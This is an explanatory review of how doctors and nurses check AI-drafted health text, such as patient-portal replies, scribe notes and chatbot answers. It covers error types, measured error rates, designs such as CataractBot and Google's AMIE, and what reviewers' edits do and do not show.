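# Expert review of AI-generated health text: what it adds to accuracy and trust, and what it costs

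## What expert review is and what it is meant to catch

In expert review of AI-generated health text, a qualified person, usually a doctor or nurse, checks what a large language model has written about health. A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The model's original text is called the draft, and the reviewer can leave it as it is, edit it, or discard it and start again. Papers also call this arrangement expert-in-the-loop or clinician-in-the-loop.

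Hospitals use AI models to draft replies to messages sent through a patient portal, the secure website where patients see their records and contact their care team. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation, draft the visit note. Models also draft discharge papers and translate instructions into a patient's language. Outside the hospital, chatbots answer questions from the public directly, and publishers use models to write leaflets and web pages. A reviewer can in principle check a reply, visit note or discharge paper against the patient's record, but can check a leaflet only against the medical evidence.

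Much of the research is on AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, which hospitals want because of the workload. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA that found patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025.

### One message, from question to signed reply

UC San Diego Health was among the first health systems to build AI-drafted replies to patients into its Epic record software. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied the pilot there in 2023 and printed some of the drafts beside the replies physicians sent. Judging from the replies, one patient had written that a sore knee was better, an elbow hurt, and some test results had not appeared.

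The software first sorts a message by type (refill, test result, paperwork or general question) and then builds a prompt. At UW Health in Wisconsin, which used the same Epic feature with GPT-4, the prompt included the patient's message, details such as name, age, allergies and medicines, and the most recent clinical note (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*). The prompt template could also pull in relevant laboratory results. At UC San Diego, the draft usually appeared in under a minute. The physician saw it next to the message, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank reply.

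The draft reply about the elbow was 103 words long. It included a sentence welcoming the news about the knee, mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy, and told the patient that no test results were available yet. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, shortening the reply to 59 words. The physician explained that x-rays were unlikely to show much without a fall or a blow, and that an examination should come before any x-ray exposure. The reply went out under the physician's name, with a standard line disclosing that software had generated part of it.

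Clinicians often rewrite AI-drafted replies heavily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

### The kinds of error

A consequential error is a mistake that could worsen a patient's care or behaviour. Most edits reviewers make do not correct errors this serious.

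A fabrication is a statement with no basis in the record or the evidence. In a pilot at UC Davis Health, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, an AI scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, although the doctor had not proposed it. Many papers use the word hallucination instead, but not always in the same sense. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any misleading medical content from a model. A hallucination rate in one paper may therefore include things that another paper leaves out.

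An omission is something the reader needs that the text leaves out. Another draft in the UC Davis pilot left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. In a reply to a patient, the missing item is often a question. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 primary-care clinicians to define what a good reply contains, including questions about symptoms and medicines and a plan for what to do if things get worse. The models they tested did poorly at asking the patient for more information.

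Review is also meant to catch statements that are true in general but wrong for a particular patient. A patient at UC San Diego wrote that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a medicine in stock, and the AI draft offered to prescribe it while also suggesting an appointment to discuss the change. The dose may well have been in stock, but the physician thought it was fairly high for this patient and worried that it could not be split, so the physician asked about side effects instead of offering the prescription.

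Outdated advice was once correct, or reflects practice that guidelines have since narrowed. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.6 Luna's answers in August 2026 still gave radiotherapy a wider role than current European guidelines do. Kim and colleagues list how fast medical knowledge changes as one of the particular difficulties of using models in medicine.

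Text can be correct but have the wrong tone or reading level, so that the patient does not take it in or takes it badly. Doctors in *Editing with AI (2025)* found drafted answers too formal and textbook-like, and some physicians at UC San Diego disliked an "overly nice" tone. Such faults seldom count as consequential, but describing a warning sign in words the patient cannot understand is not much better than leaving it out. Models may need less help with tone and reading level than with other problems. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* compared models with clinicians on leaflets about jaw-joint disorders. It found that the models were good at short sentences and practical instructions, but that clinicians were still necessary for medical accuracy and cultural fit.

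A reviewer can judge tone and reading level from the text alone. Spotting outdated advice takes a current guideline, or a reviewer who knows it, but no patient record. A few fabrications are absurd enough to stand out. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care". Most fabrications are harder to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that had "severe" where the record had "moderate" for a patient's narrowed heart valve. Both are ordinary phrases, and only the record shows which is right. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test with simulated medication histories in which the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, a routine chart entry.

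To catch omissions and advice that does not suit the patient, a reviewer nearly always needs the patient's record or, for a visit note, the recording or a memory of the visit. Even these are sometimes not enough. For example, only the patient with the sore elbow may have known whether they had fallen. A reviewer who has only the draft can fix its tone and catch outdated advice, but is unlikely to catch the other kinds of error.

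### How often drafts go wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what they believe to be the largest manual count of errors in AI-generated visit notes. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, varying the prompt and the steps of the workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

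Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained fabrications in the broad sense, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Nearly a third of the 191 were negations, where the note denied a clinically relevant fact. The notes also left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) that belonged in them, and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. The 1.47% and 3.45% rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. A fabrication was more likely to be dangerous than an omission, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one.

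Spread over 450 notes, that is about 0.8 major errors per note, but the rate varied widely between configurations. One configuration, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. One of the best produced two major fabrications and no major omissions. The error rate therefore depends on the prompt and the workflow as much as on the model, which here was a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and they started from the prompts in the company's own product.

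The ratio of fabrications to omissions also varies with the task. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, applied the same major/minor criteria and found 19 fabrications, ten of them major, but only one omission.

The share of whole texts with a serious error is more useful for planning a review than the share of sentences with one, because a reviewer signs the whole text. Taylor and colleagues report this share for visit notes. For newer models, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares ward-round records written by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for 256 poisoning cases with the physicians' originals. Ekenci and Altan put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and in 2026.

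| Source | Text and writer | What counted as serious | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Visit notes, AI scribe, July–August 2024 | Risk of harm rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 19 of 356 (5.3%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ward-round records, GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 of 256 (2.0%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ward-round records, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, November 2025 | As above | 8 of 256 (3.1%) |
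| Zhu and colleagues | Ward-round records, physicians | As above | 2 of 256 (0.8%) |
| Ekenci and Altan | Chatbot answers, GPT-4o, December 2024 | Clinically misleading or incorrect | 8 of 61 (13.1%) |
| Ekenci and Altan | Chatbot answers, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | As above | 4 of 61 (6.6%) |

These figures are hard to compare directly, and most of them are probably low. The UC Davis physicians rated drafts of their own visits, typically within hours but without checking a recording, so the count omits any errors they didn't notice. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold that would exclude a mistake that led to extra treatment or temporary harm, even though such a mistake would be consequential. The improvement in the chatbot answers is based on four questions and could be due to chance.

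Access to patient records also seems to matter a good deal. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six Mayo Clinic clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. The clinicians saw no need for edits in about 28% of Epic's drafts and roughly 70% of those from two in-house systems that retrieved information from the hospital record and the radiotherapy database. These figures reflect the clinicians' impressions rather than measured error rates, and the clinicians agreed only weakly with one another about correctness.

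### Reliability and trust

Readers may believe a text whether or not it is reliable, so the aim is calibrated trust, which is high when the text is right and low when it is wrong. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, treats calibration as a skill that both patients and clinicians need, and argues that existing literacy tests do not measure it. Kim and colleagues point out that patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice from an AI. This makes calibration hard for them and leaves them to judge the advice by how it reads and who signed it.

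Review can make a text more reliable without changing the outward signs of its reliability, or strengthen those signs without improving the text. At UW Health, patients knew in general that AI might help with drafting, but individual messages carried no label. A physician who removed a dangerous sentence from a draft made the reply more reliable, but the patient had no way of knowing that the physician had corrected it.

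A message can also carry a sign of review regardless of what the reviewer did. At UC San Diego, the software adds a line by default stating that the named physician "reviewed and edited" the message. In the elbow example, the draft already ended with that line, under the name of an Epic employee, before the physician had changed anything. The patient would see the same assurance whether the physician glanced at the draft or checked every claim. Polished writing can mislead in a similar way. Between 2024 and 2026, the overall quality score that two urologists gave ChatGPT's answers rose from 3.75 to 4.82 out of 5, while the gain in accuracy was much less clear.

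### The residual error rate

What reaches the reader depends on the drafts and on the reviewer, and a short formula keeps the two apart:

residual error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Here p is the share of drafts that have a consequential error. The detection rate, d, is the share of those drafts that the reviewer repairs; noticing the error but leaving it in does not count. The spoiling rate, f, is the share of sound drafts to which the reviewer adds a consequential error. The first term is the share of all drafts that were faulty and were not repaired, and the second is the share that were sound until the reviewer added an error. Their sum is the share of texts that contain a consequential error after review.

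People tend to forget f, but there is no reason to assume it is zero. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the physicians' own records had about as many fabrications as the models' records, along with slips such as writing grams for milligrams. Even in the elbow reply, the physician's shorter version dropped the line about the test results. That was probably harmless, but a similar cut could remove a warning.

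Under this formula, review lowers the error rate only when pd is larger than (1 − p)f. A poor model easily meets this condition. As p falls, reviewers have fewer errors to repair and more sound drafts to spoil, so an f that hardly mattered before can cancel much of the benefit.

d can also change when p changes. It is an average over errors that are easy to see and errors that can be found only by checking the record, and a new model can change the mix. A reviewer who has passed a long run of good drafts may also read the next one less closely, an effect known as automation bias. Researchers measure d by planting known errors in drafts, and edit counts can't replace that measurement. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a note, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the aspirin was removed.

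## Where to place the expert: before, during or after the text is written

An expert can work on the documents a model draws from, on each draft, or on texts that readers already have. The choice determines how long readers wait, how much time experts spend, and which errors reach readers before anyone has checked for them.

Before the model writes anything, experts can choose and edit the source documents, and developers can instruct the model to answer only from those documents. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) prints such an instruction for Dora, a telephone agent that answers British patients' questions about recovering from cataract surgery. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a Google system that draws on current clinical guidelines and drug formularies. Curating the sources lowers p, the share of faulty drafts, and is the obvious remedy for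 outdated advice. Experts do most of the work once instead of for every text. But nobody checks the individual text, and a model can still misread a good document or apply it to the wrong patient.

In pre-release review, an expert approves each text before the reader sees it, as physicians at UC San Diego did with replies to patients. Every reader has to wait for the review, even when the draft was fine.

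In post-release verification, the reader gets the text immediately, marked as unverified, and an expert confirms or corrects it later. The reader may act on an error before it is corrected, so the length of the delay matters. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version at the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate every reply from the company's chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

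Experts can also review only the cases that the system escalates to them. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. Reviewing only escalated cases saves a great deal of expert time, but experts never see the faulty drafts that the system fails to escalate. If the system escalates half of all faulty drafts and the experts repair 90% of those, only 45% of faulty drafts are repaired.

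In a sample audit, experts check a random share of the texts, usually after release. Some American nurse practitioners already work under similar agreements, which let a physician audit their charts or prescriptions. If the sample is large enough, an audit shows how often the texts are wrong, so that someone can fix the prompt or the sources. It does little for the individual reader, whose text is probably not in the sample.

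Many systems involve experts at more than one stage. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot at an Indian eye hospital, answers from curated sources. Experts verify its answers after they are sent, and a senior surgeon updates the sources daily.

### How CataractBot works

Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore developed CataractBot, which uses GPT-4, for cataract patients and the attendants who accompany them to hospital. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *CataractBot*.

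Hospital staff first put together the source documents, including the consent form, common questions, and instructions for before and after surgery. A general model would lack local information, such as which Indian foods a patient might ask about, or that surgeons there often favour a cheaper manual technique over the one most common worldwide. A doctor and a patient coordinator then collected 153 real questions over a week and judged the model's answers. Where the answers fell short, staff improved the documents or added new ones. They went through this process three times.

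A medical question then goes through these steps:

1. The patient types, speaks or taps a question in one of five languages. The software finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them or replies that it doesn't know. The answer carries a question mark to show that it is unverified.
2. The patient's surgeon receives the question, the answer, the patient's basic details and citations of the documents used. The message asks, "Is the answer accurate and complete?" The surgeon can tap "Yes" or "No", or pass the question to a patient coordinator, who deals with matters such as scheduling and insurance.
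3. If the surgeon taps "Yes", a green tick replaces the question mark and the patient gets a notification.
4. If the surgeon taps "No", a red cross appears and the patient gets a message to wait for a correction. The surgeon types the correction in free text, shorthand included. GPT-4 merges it with the original answer, and the patient receives the new version with a green tick.
5. If three hours pass without verification, a second doctor also receives the question. After six hours both doctors get a reminder. Three times a day they also get a list of everything that has waited longer than six hours.
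6. Every evening a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and decides which ones apply to patients in general. The surgeon can edit these before the software adds them to the source documents overnight. The model has instructions to give these additions priority.

Coordinators verify answers to logistical questions in the same way.

The designers considered holding back each answer until a doctor had verified it, but hospital staff persuaded them that patients who had to wait would phone repeatedly or look online instead. The surgeons often see about 50 patients and perform about 10 cataract operations in a day, and can be out of reach for hours.

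In step 4, the surgeon never sees the merged answer, which saves time but means the patient gets a green tick on wording that no doctor has read. Users in an early pilot said they trusted the bot because experts verified its answers, so a misplaced tick could do harm. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, checked 60 merged answers at random and found that all of them included the correction properly. That sample would probably reveal a fault that affected more than one merged answer in twenty, but it could easily miss a rarer one.

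### The 24-week deployment

The hospital ran CataractBot for 24 weeks between December 2023 and May 2024. Staff signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. Their 1,992 messages included 1,268 medical questions and 529 logistical ones; the rest were small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators verified the bot's answers.

The bot took about nine seconds to answer, and the experts took 160 minutes on average to verify the answer. Just over half of the medical questions went to the second doctor. The experts verified 91.71% of the 1,797 answers that needed it. Of the rest, they never responded to 131 and marked 18 "No" without supplying a correction. The users who received those 18 answers saw a red cross and a promise of a better answer, but never got one.

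Doctors rated 84.52% of the medical answers accurate and complete, and coordinators gave the same rating to 69.46% of the logistical answers. These percentages exclude unverified answers but include the bot's "I don't know" replies. *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) gives separate counts. Without the "I don't know" replies, doctors accepted 1,033 of the 1,145 medical answers they checked, or 90.2%. Most of their corrections added information, and only 7.8% of the corrections to medical answers changed a fact.

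The curated sources seem to have kept fabrications rare. The researchers found just five answers containing statements with no basis in the retrieved documents. In one, a patient had written only "Reports?", and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports, although it had no way to check.

Experts marked 65.60% of all answers, medical and logistical, as accurate and complete over the first four weeks, and 84.62% over the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the corrections the senior surgeon added to the sources. That is plausible, since "I don't know" replies also became less common. But the study had no control group, so the rise could also reflect easier questions or less demanding reviewers.

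These accuracy figures come from the experts' own verdicts, and no independent doctor rated the answers again. A busy surgeon also has a reason to be lenient, because "Yes" takes one tap and "No" means writing a correction. Doctors tapped "Yes" for 32 of the 118 "I don't know" replies to medical questions. Some of those questions may have been unanswerable, but "I don't know" is rarely a complete answer. The 84.52% is therefore best read as the share of answers that doctors accepted. The detection rate, d, is unknown because nobody counted the errors that doctors approved.

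Questions about a patient's own case often went unanswered. The designers had kept the bot away from patient records to protect privacy, so it couldn't tell people when their surgery was, which many asked the day before. Coordinators had to answer each of these questions by hand, and because the answers couldn't be reused for other patients, this didn't reduce their future workload. Coordinators left 25.14% of logistical questions unresolved, while doctors left 1.26% of medical questions unresolved. The bot also failed to follow conversations. When an expert asked for a patient's hospital number and the patient sent it, the bot replied "I don't know". One attendant who asked when to come to the hospital then tapped nine suggested questions, each of which could add to the experts' queue.

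Doctors also disagreed with one another. The bot told a patient to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and a doctor approved the answer. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that version to the sources as well. The bot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to their own preference. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the source documents. The patient would then get consistent advice, but this would not settle which doctor was right. Anyone who updates sources from reviewers' corrections should at least check for existing advice on the same point before adding more.

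### Comparing the positions on the same questions

The table uses the published counts to estimate how other arrangements would have handled the same 1,268 medical questions. Doctors rejected 112 answers in which the bot gave actual information. The table counts these as the faulty ones, although many only lacked detail and few would count as consequential errors.

| Arrangement | Answers sent to doctors | Patient's wait for a first answer | What happens to the 112 faulty answers |
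|---|---|---|---|
| Curated sources only | None | About 9 seconds | Patients read them all, with no correction |
| Pre-release review | 1,268 | About 2 hours 40 minutes | Doctors correct them before patients see them |
| Post-release verification (the actual design) | 1,268 | About 9 seconds | Patients read them all; nearly all get a correction, on average more than two and a half hours later |
| Escalation of "I don't know" replies only | 118 | About 9 seconds, but hours for a useful answer to the 118 | Patients read them all, with no correction |
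| Random audit of 10% | About 127 | About 9 seconds | Patients read them all; doctors find about 11 |

These estimates assume that doctors would have worked at the same speed and made the same judgements in every arrangement. Errors that doctors approved by mistake would have reached patients in every row.

Expert review takes the same time before release as after it. Review before release would have kept 112 faulty answers from patients, but would have delayed more than a thousand acceptable ones by hours. The better choice depends on what a patient could do in those hours. Wrong advice about washing hair next week does little harm if it is corrected the same afternoon, but a wrong answer about which medicines to take on the morning of surgery might do a lot. Someone with sudden pain or loss of vision shouldn't have to wait for either kind of review, and needs to be told to contact the hospital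 immediately.

In the table, escalation gives doctors 91% fewer answers to read, but it would have caught none of the 112 faulty answers, because the bot had not replied "I don't know" to any of those questions. To catch such errors, an escalation rule has to either detect wrong answers that look right or send every question on certain subjects, such as medicines or new symptoms, to a doctor. Alan goes further with Mo and excludes high-risk conversations altogether.

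The audit is no better at protecting the patients who use the bot that week. Still, with 127 checks, the hospital could have roughly estimated how often doctors rejected an answer, for a tenth of the effort.

### Approval first: guardrailed AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues built a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that can take a patient's history, but a physician must approve any diagnosis or recommendation for that patient before the patient receives it.

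One part of the system, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviews the patient. Another checks each reply for individual advice, and rewrites it if necessary, before the patient sees it. At the end of the interview, the system summarises the patient's answers and asks the patient to confirm the summary. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees both drafts beside the full transcript, can edit them, and then either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

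In the test, actors played the patient in each of 60 written scenarios three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule about advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

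The reviewing physicians released g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Nobody measured how long a real patient would wait for the physician to open the case.

Even with pre-release review, some advice reached patients unchecked. The raters judged that g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of its conversations. The exceptions were borderline, such as a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The interview also reached the patient without any human check, and a missed question can matter as much as a wrong statement. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed as important to ask about, more than either group of clinicians did. The researchers note that a good clinician would not be expected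 to ask about every one.

More troubling, the physicians' edits reduced the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 21.7% of scenarios and improved it in only 6.7%. Before editing, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios. In 43.3% of scenarios, independent raters thought the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately. The 21.7% figure is not the spoiling rate, f, because a lower quality score doesn't necessarily mean a new consequential error. It is still evidence against assuming that a physician's approval makes a draft better.

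Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The physicians had no specific training for this kind of review, and they and the raters may have disagreed about what the notes were for. A draft that starts with a high score also has more room to fall than to rise. The physicians did consistently correct made-up details, which the diagnostic scores may not capture. In interviews, they complained that the software gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly, and a reviewer needs some such way to ask for a missing fact. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

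### A physician watching live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE based on Gemini 2.5 with 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The researchers placed the physician at a different point in the process than in g-AMIE, and this version told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for approval.

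A physician watched each chat through a shared screen and could interrupt if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. Straight after the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. A patient might therefore read incorrect information, but would hear the correction within minutes.

The physicians never had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues record three occasions when a physician stepped in with a remark. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News (2026) reports in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real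 patients* that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

The results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of selected patients. Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. Live supervision also takes more expert time than any other arrangement described here, because a physician must attend the whole chat, help with technical problems and talk to the patient afterwards. That makes sense for a first trial, but it would be hard to justify as a way of saving physicians' time.

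The study also included a later check, which was less reliable. The doctor who would see the patient was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. A hospital that relies on a later reader to catch errors should check that the text arrives in time and that someone opens it.

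*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health, which is planned to compare AI-supported virtual care with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing in August. The announcement does not mention comparing different ways of placing the physician.

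## What reviewers change in a draft, and whether the text gets better

The reviewer's tasks are much the same at any stage of the process. The reviewer reads the draft, compares its statements with the patient's record and its advice with the medical evidence, and looks for anything important that is missing. Before making any edits, the reviewer must also judge whether the advice suits the patient, who may live alone or take a medicine that changes what the advice should be.

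Researchers know a good deal about how reviewers edit drafts but much less about how they check them. This is because software logs record which words changed and how long the draft was open, but not whether a doctor who left a dose unchanged had looked it up.

### Nine surgeons and 144 questions

In *Editing with AI*, a study conducted in June and July 2025, nine eye surgeons from the hospital group that runs CataractBot answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, taken from the chatbot's deployment. They wrote some answers without a draft, edited a GPT-4o draft directly for others, and for the rest could revise the draft only by telling the model what to change. Each question received one answer by each method. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and likely harm, without knowing which method had produced them.

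| | Typed from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
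| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons accepted most drafts unchanged. Changing a draft by hand took about as long as typing an answer from scratch, so almost all the time saved came from the unchanged drafts. Judging from the averages, surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each of those. A draft was roughly 60 words long, so they had time to read it but probably not to look anything up, though they may not have needed to for routine questions in their own specialty.

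When surgeons did change a draft, they most often deleted text. Across both editing methods, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and 9 changes of wording or layout. Surgeons removed repetition and nearly every closing line that told patients to consult their doctor. They also adapted the text to India, which the prompt had not mentioned, for example by changing dollars to rupees and telling patients to avoid sunlight and dust after surgery.

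Some corrections mattered. One question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and GPT-4o's draft answer was no. A surgeon editing the text directly changed this to say that some steps do use needles. Another surgeon instructed the model to remove the first sentence. That removed the false statement but seems to have left the patient without a direct answer. A different draft advised six hours without food before surgery. Most cataract patients have a local anaesthetic, and a surgeon pointed out that they need to fast for only two hours.

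Surgeons also let through advice they would not have given themselves. One draft told patients they could take a "head bath", meaning wash their hair, after one week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong". The researchers treat this as a sign of automation bias, and another surgeon said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." Leaving the advice in could also be reasonable tolerance, since CataractBot's doctors could not agree on hair washing either. But if surgeons correct a draft only when they strongly disagree, the model's advice will gradually replace their own without anyone deciding that it should.

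Editing by instruction introduced some errors. In five cases the model made the wrong change, such as deleting the second sentence when the surgeon had asked it to delete the third. The software highlighted every change, which helped surgeons notice mistakes and try again. CataractBot's surgeons can't do this because they never see the merged answer.

Answers that started from a draft scored higher than typed answers on accuracy, completeness and safety. This does not show that review improved the drafts, because the raters did not also score all 144 untouched drafts. With direct editing, 110 of the 144 final answers were GPT-4o's text, unchanged and approved by a surgeon. The typed answers were also about a quarter as long, which must have hurt their completeness scores. The study is good evidence that lightly reviewed drafts can be better than what a busy surgeon types in under a minute.

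### What clinicians change in visit notes

The surgeons answered general questions and had no patient record to check, while a doctor who reviews an AI scribe's note has usually just seen the patient.

In the 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe, and the vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. The median share of words changed was 9%, but the amount of editing varied widely. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in a note, and another changed 69.3%.

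In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the content of the changes by comparing drafts with final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine, between September 2024 and August 2025. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial AI scribes. Eight coders divided the changes into 713 edits and labeled each one, using more than one label where necessary.

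Most of the edits concerned clinical content: 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. Edits that only swapped a lay term for a medical one, adjusted an abbreviation or altered the tone were much less common. Clinicians corrected names and pronouns, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, and replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Specialists added details that a general draft lacked, such as which finger a patient had trouble moving and how much exertion made a heart patient breathless.

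Clinicians also made the drafts less certain. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. One draft stated that a patient had dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease. After a negative blood panel, the clinician changed this to a suspected drug rash. Even a short edit like this could change how the next doctor treats the patient.

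Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Some edits presumably added facts from the patient's record, which most scribes could not access. The sample also included only notes with at least one edit, so it cannot show how often clinicians approved a bad draft unchanged.

British family doctors describe similar differences in how much they edit. In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026, *Ambient AI in primary care*) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners, 141 of whom were using an AI scribe. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of documents. Yet 41% said they corrected nearly all their documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 20 of the 141 said the errors they found had significant or critical implications. All these figures are self-reported, and they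 exclude any errors the doctors did not notice.

### Why edit counts do not measure the quality of review

The UC Davis figures suggest that the amount of editing is an unreliable sign of how carefully a note was reviewed. The pilot's three ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of the drafts they assessed the top score for safety, meaning they reported no significant errors. In the editing data, specialists in the same field changed a median of 34.4% of the words in a note, compared with 8.3% in family practice. The two sets of figures cover different notes, and few of them, but these specialists seem to have rewritten about a third of a typical draft for reasons other than safety.

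Across all specialties, physicians reported no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, but left only 14.9% of the measured notes unedited. They must therefore have edited many drafts in which they saw nothing wrong.

Much of this editing reflects personal taste. Seegmiller and colleagues built a method for estimating how much a clinician would edit a drafted reply, and found that preferences varied so much that a model would have to adapt to each clinician. In the blinded test of g-AMIE, physicians edited the treatment plan in 50% of the system's notes, but also in about 60% of the notes written by other clinicians. The 50% rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians edit one another's plans.

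The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In a 500-word note, changing "severe" to "moderate" alters 0.2% of the words but could change a patient's treatment. Turning the whole note into bullet points might alter half of it without affecting the patient's care, so software that averages the two edits will mainly measure formatting.

Cao and colleagues found that clinicians generally expected to put more effort into editing drafts when the patient's message was more difficult. Edits might therefore increase in a month when patients ask harder questions, even if the model and the reviewers stay the same.

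Low edit counts are hardest to interpret. The British doctors who corrected a tenth of their documents or fewer may have had straightforward patients and good drafts, or they may have stopped reading closely. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking trends in heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that vigilance is changing. This seems sensible as long as a change in the trend prompts someone to read the notes. If a manager instead sets a target for editing, doctors can meet it by rearranging sentences.

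### Comparing the text before and after review

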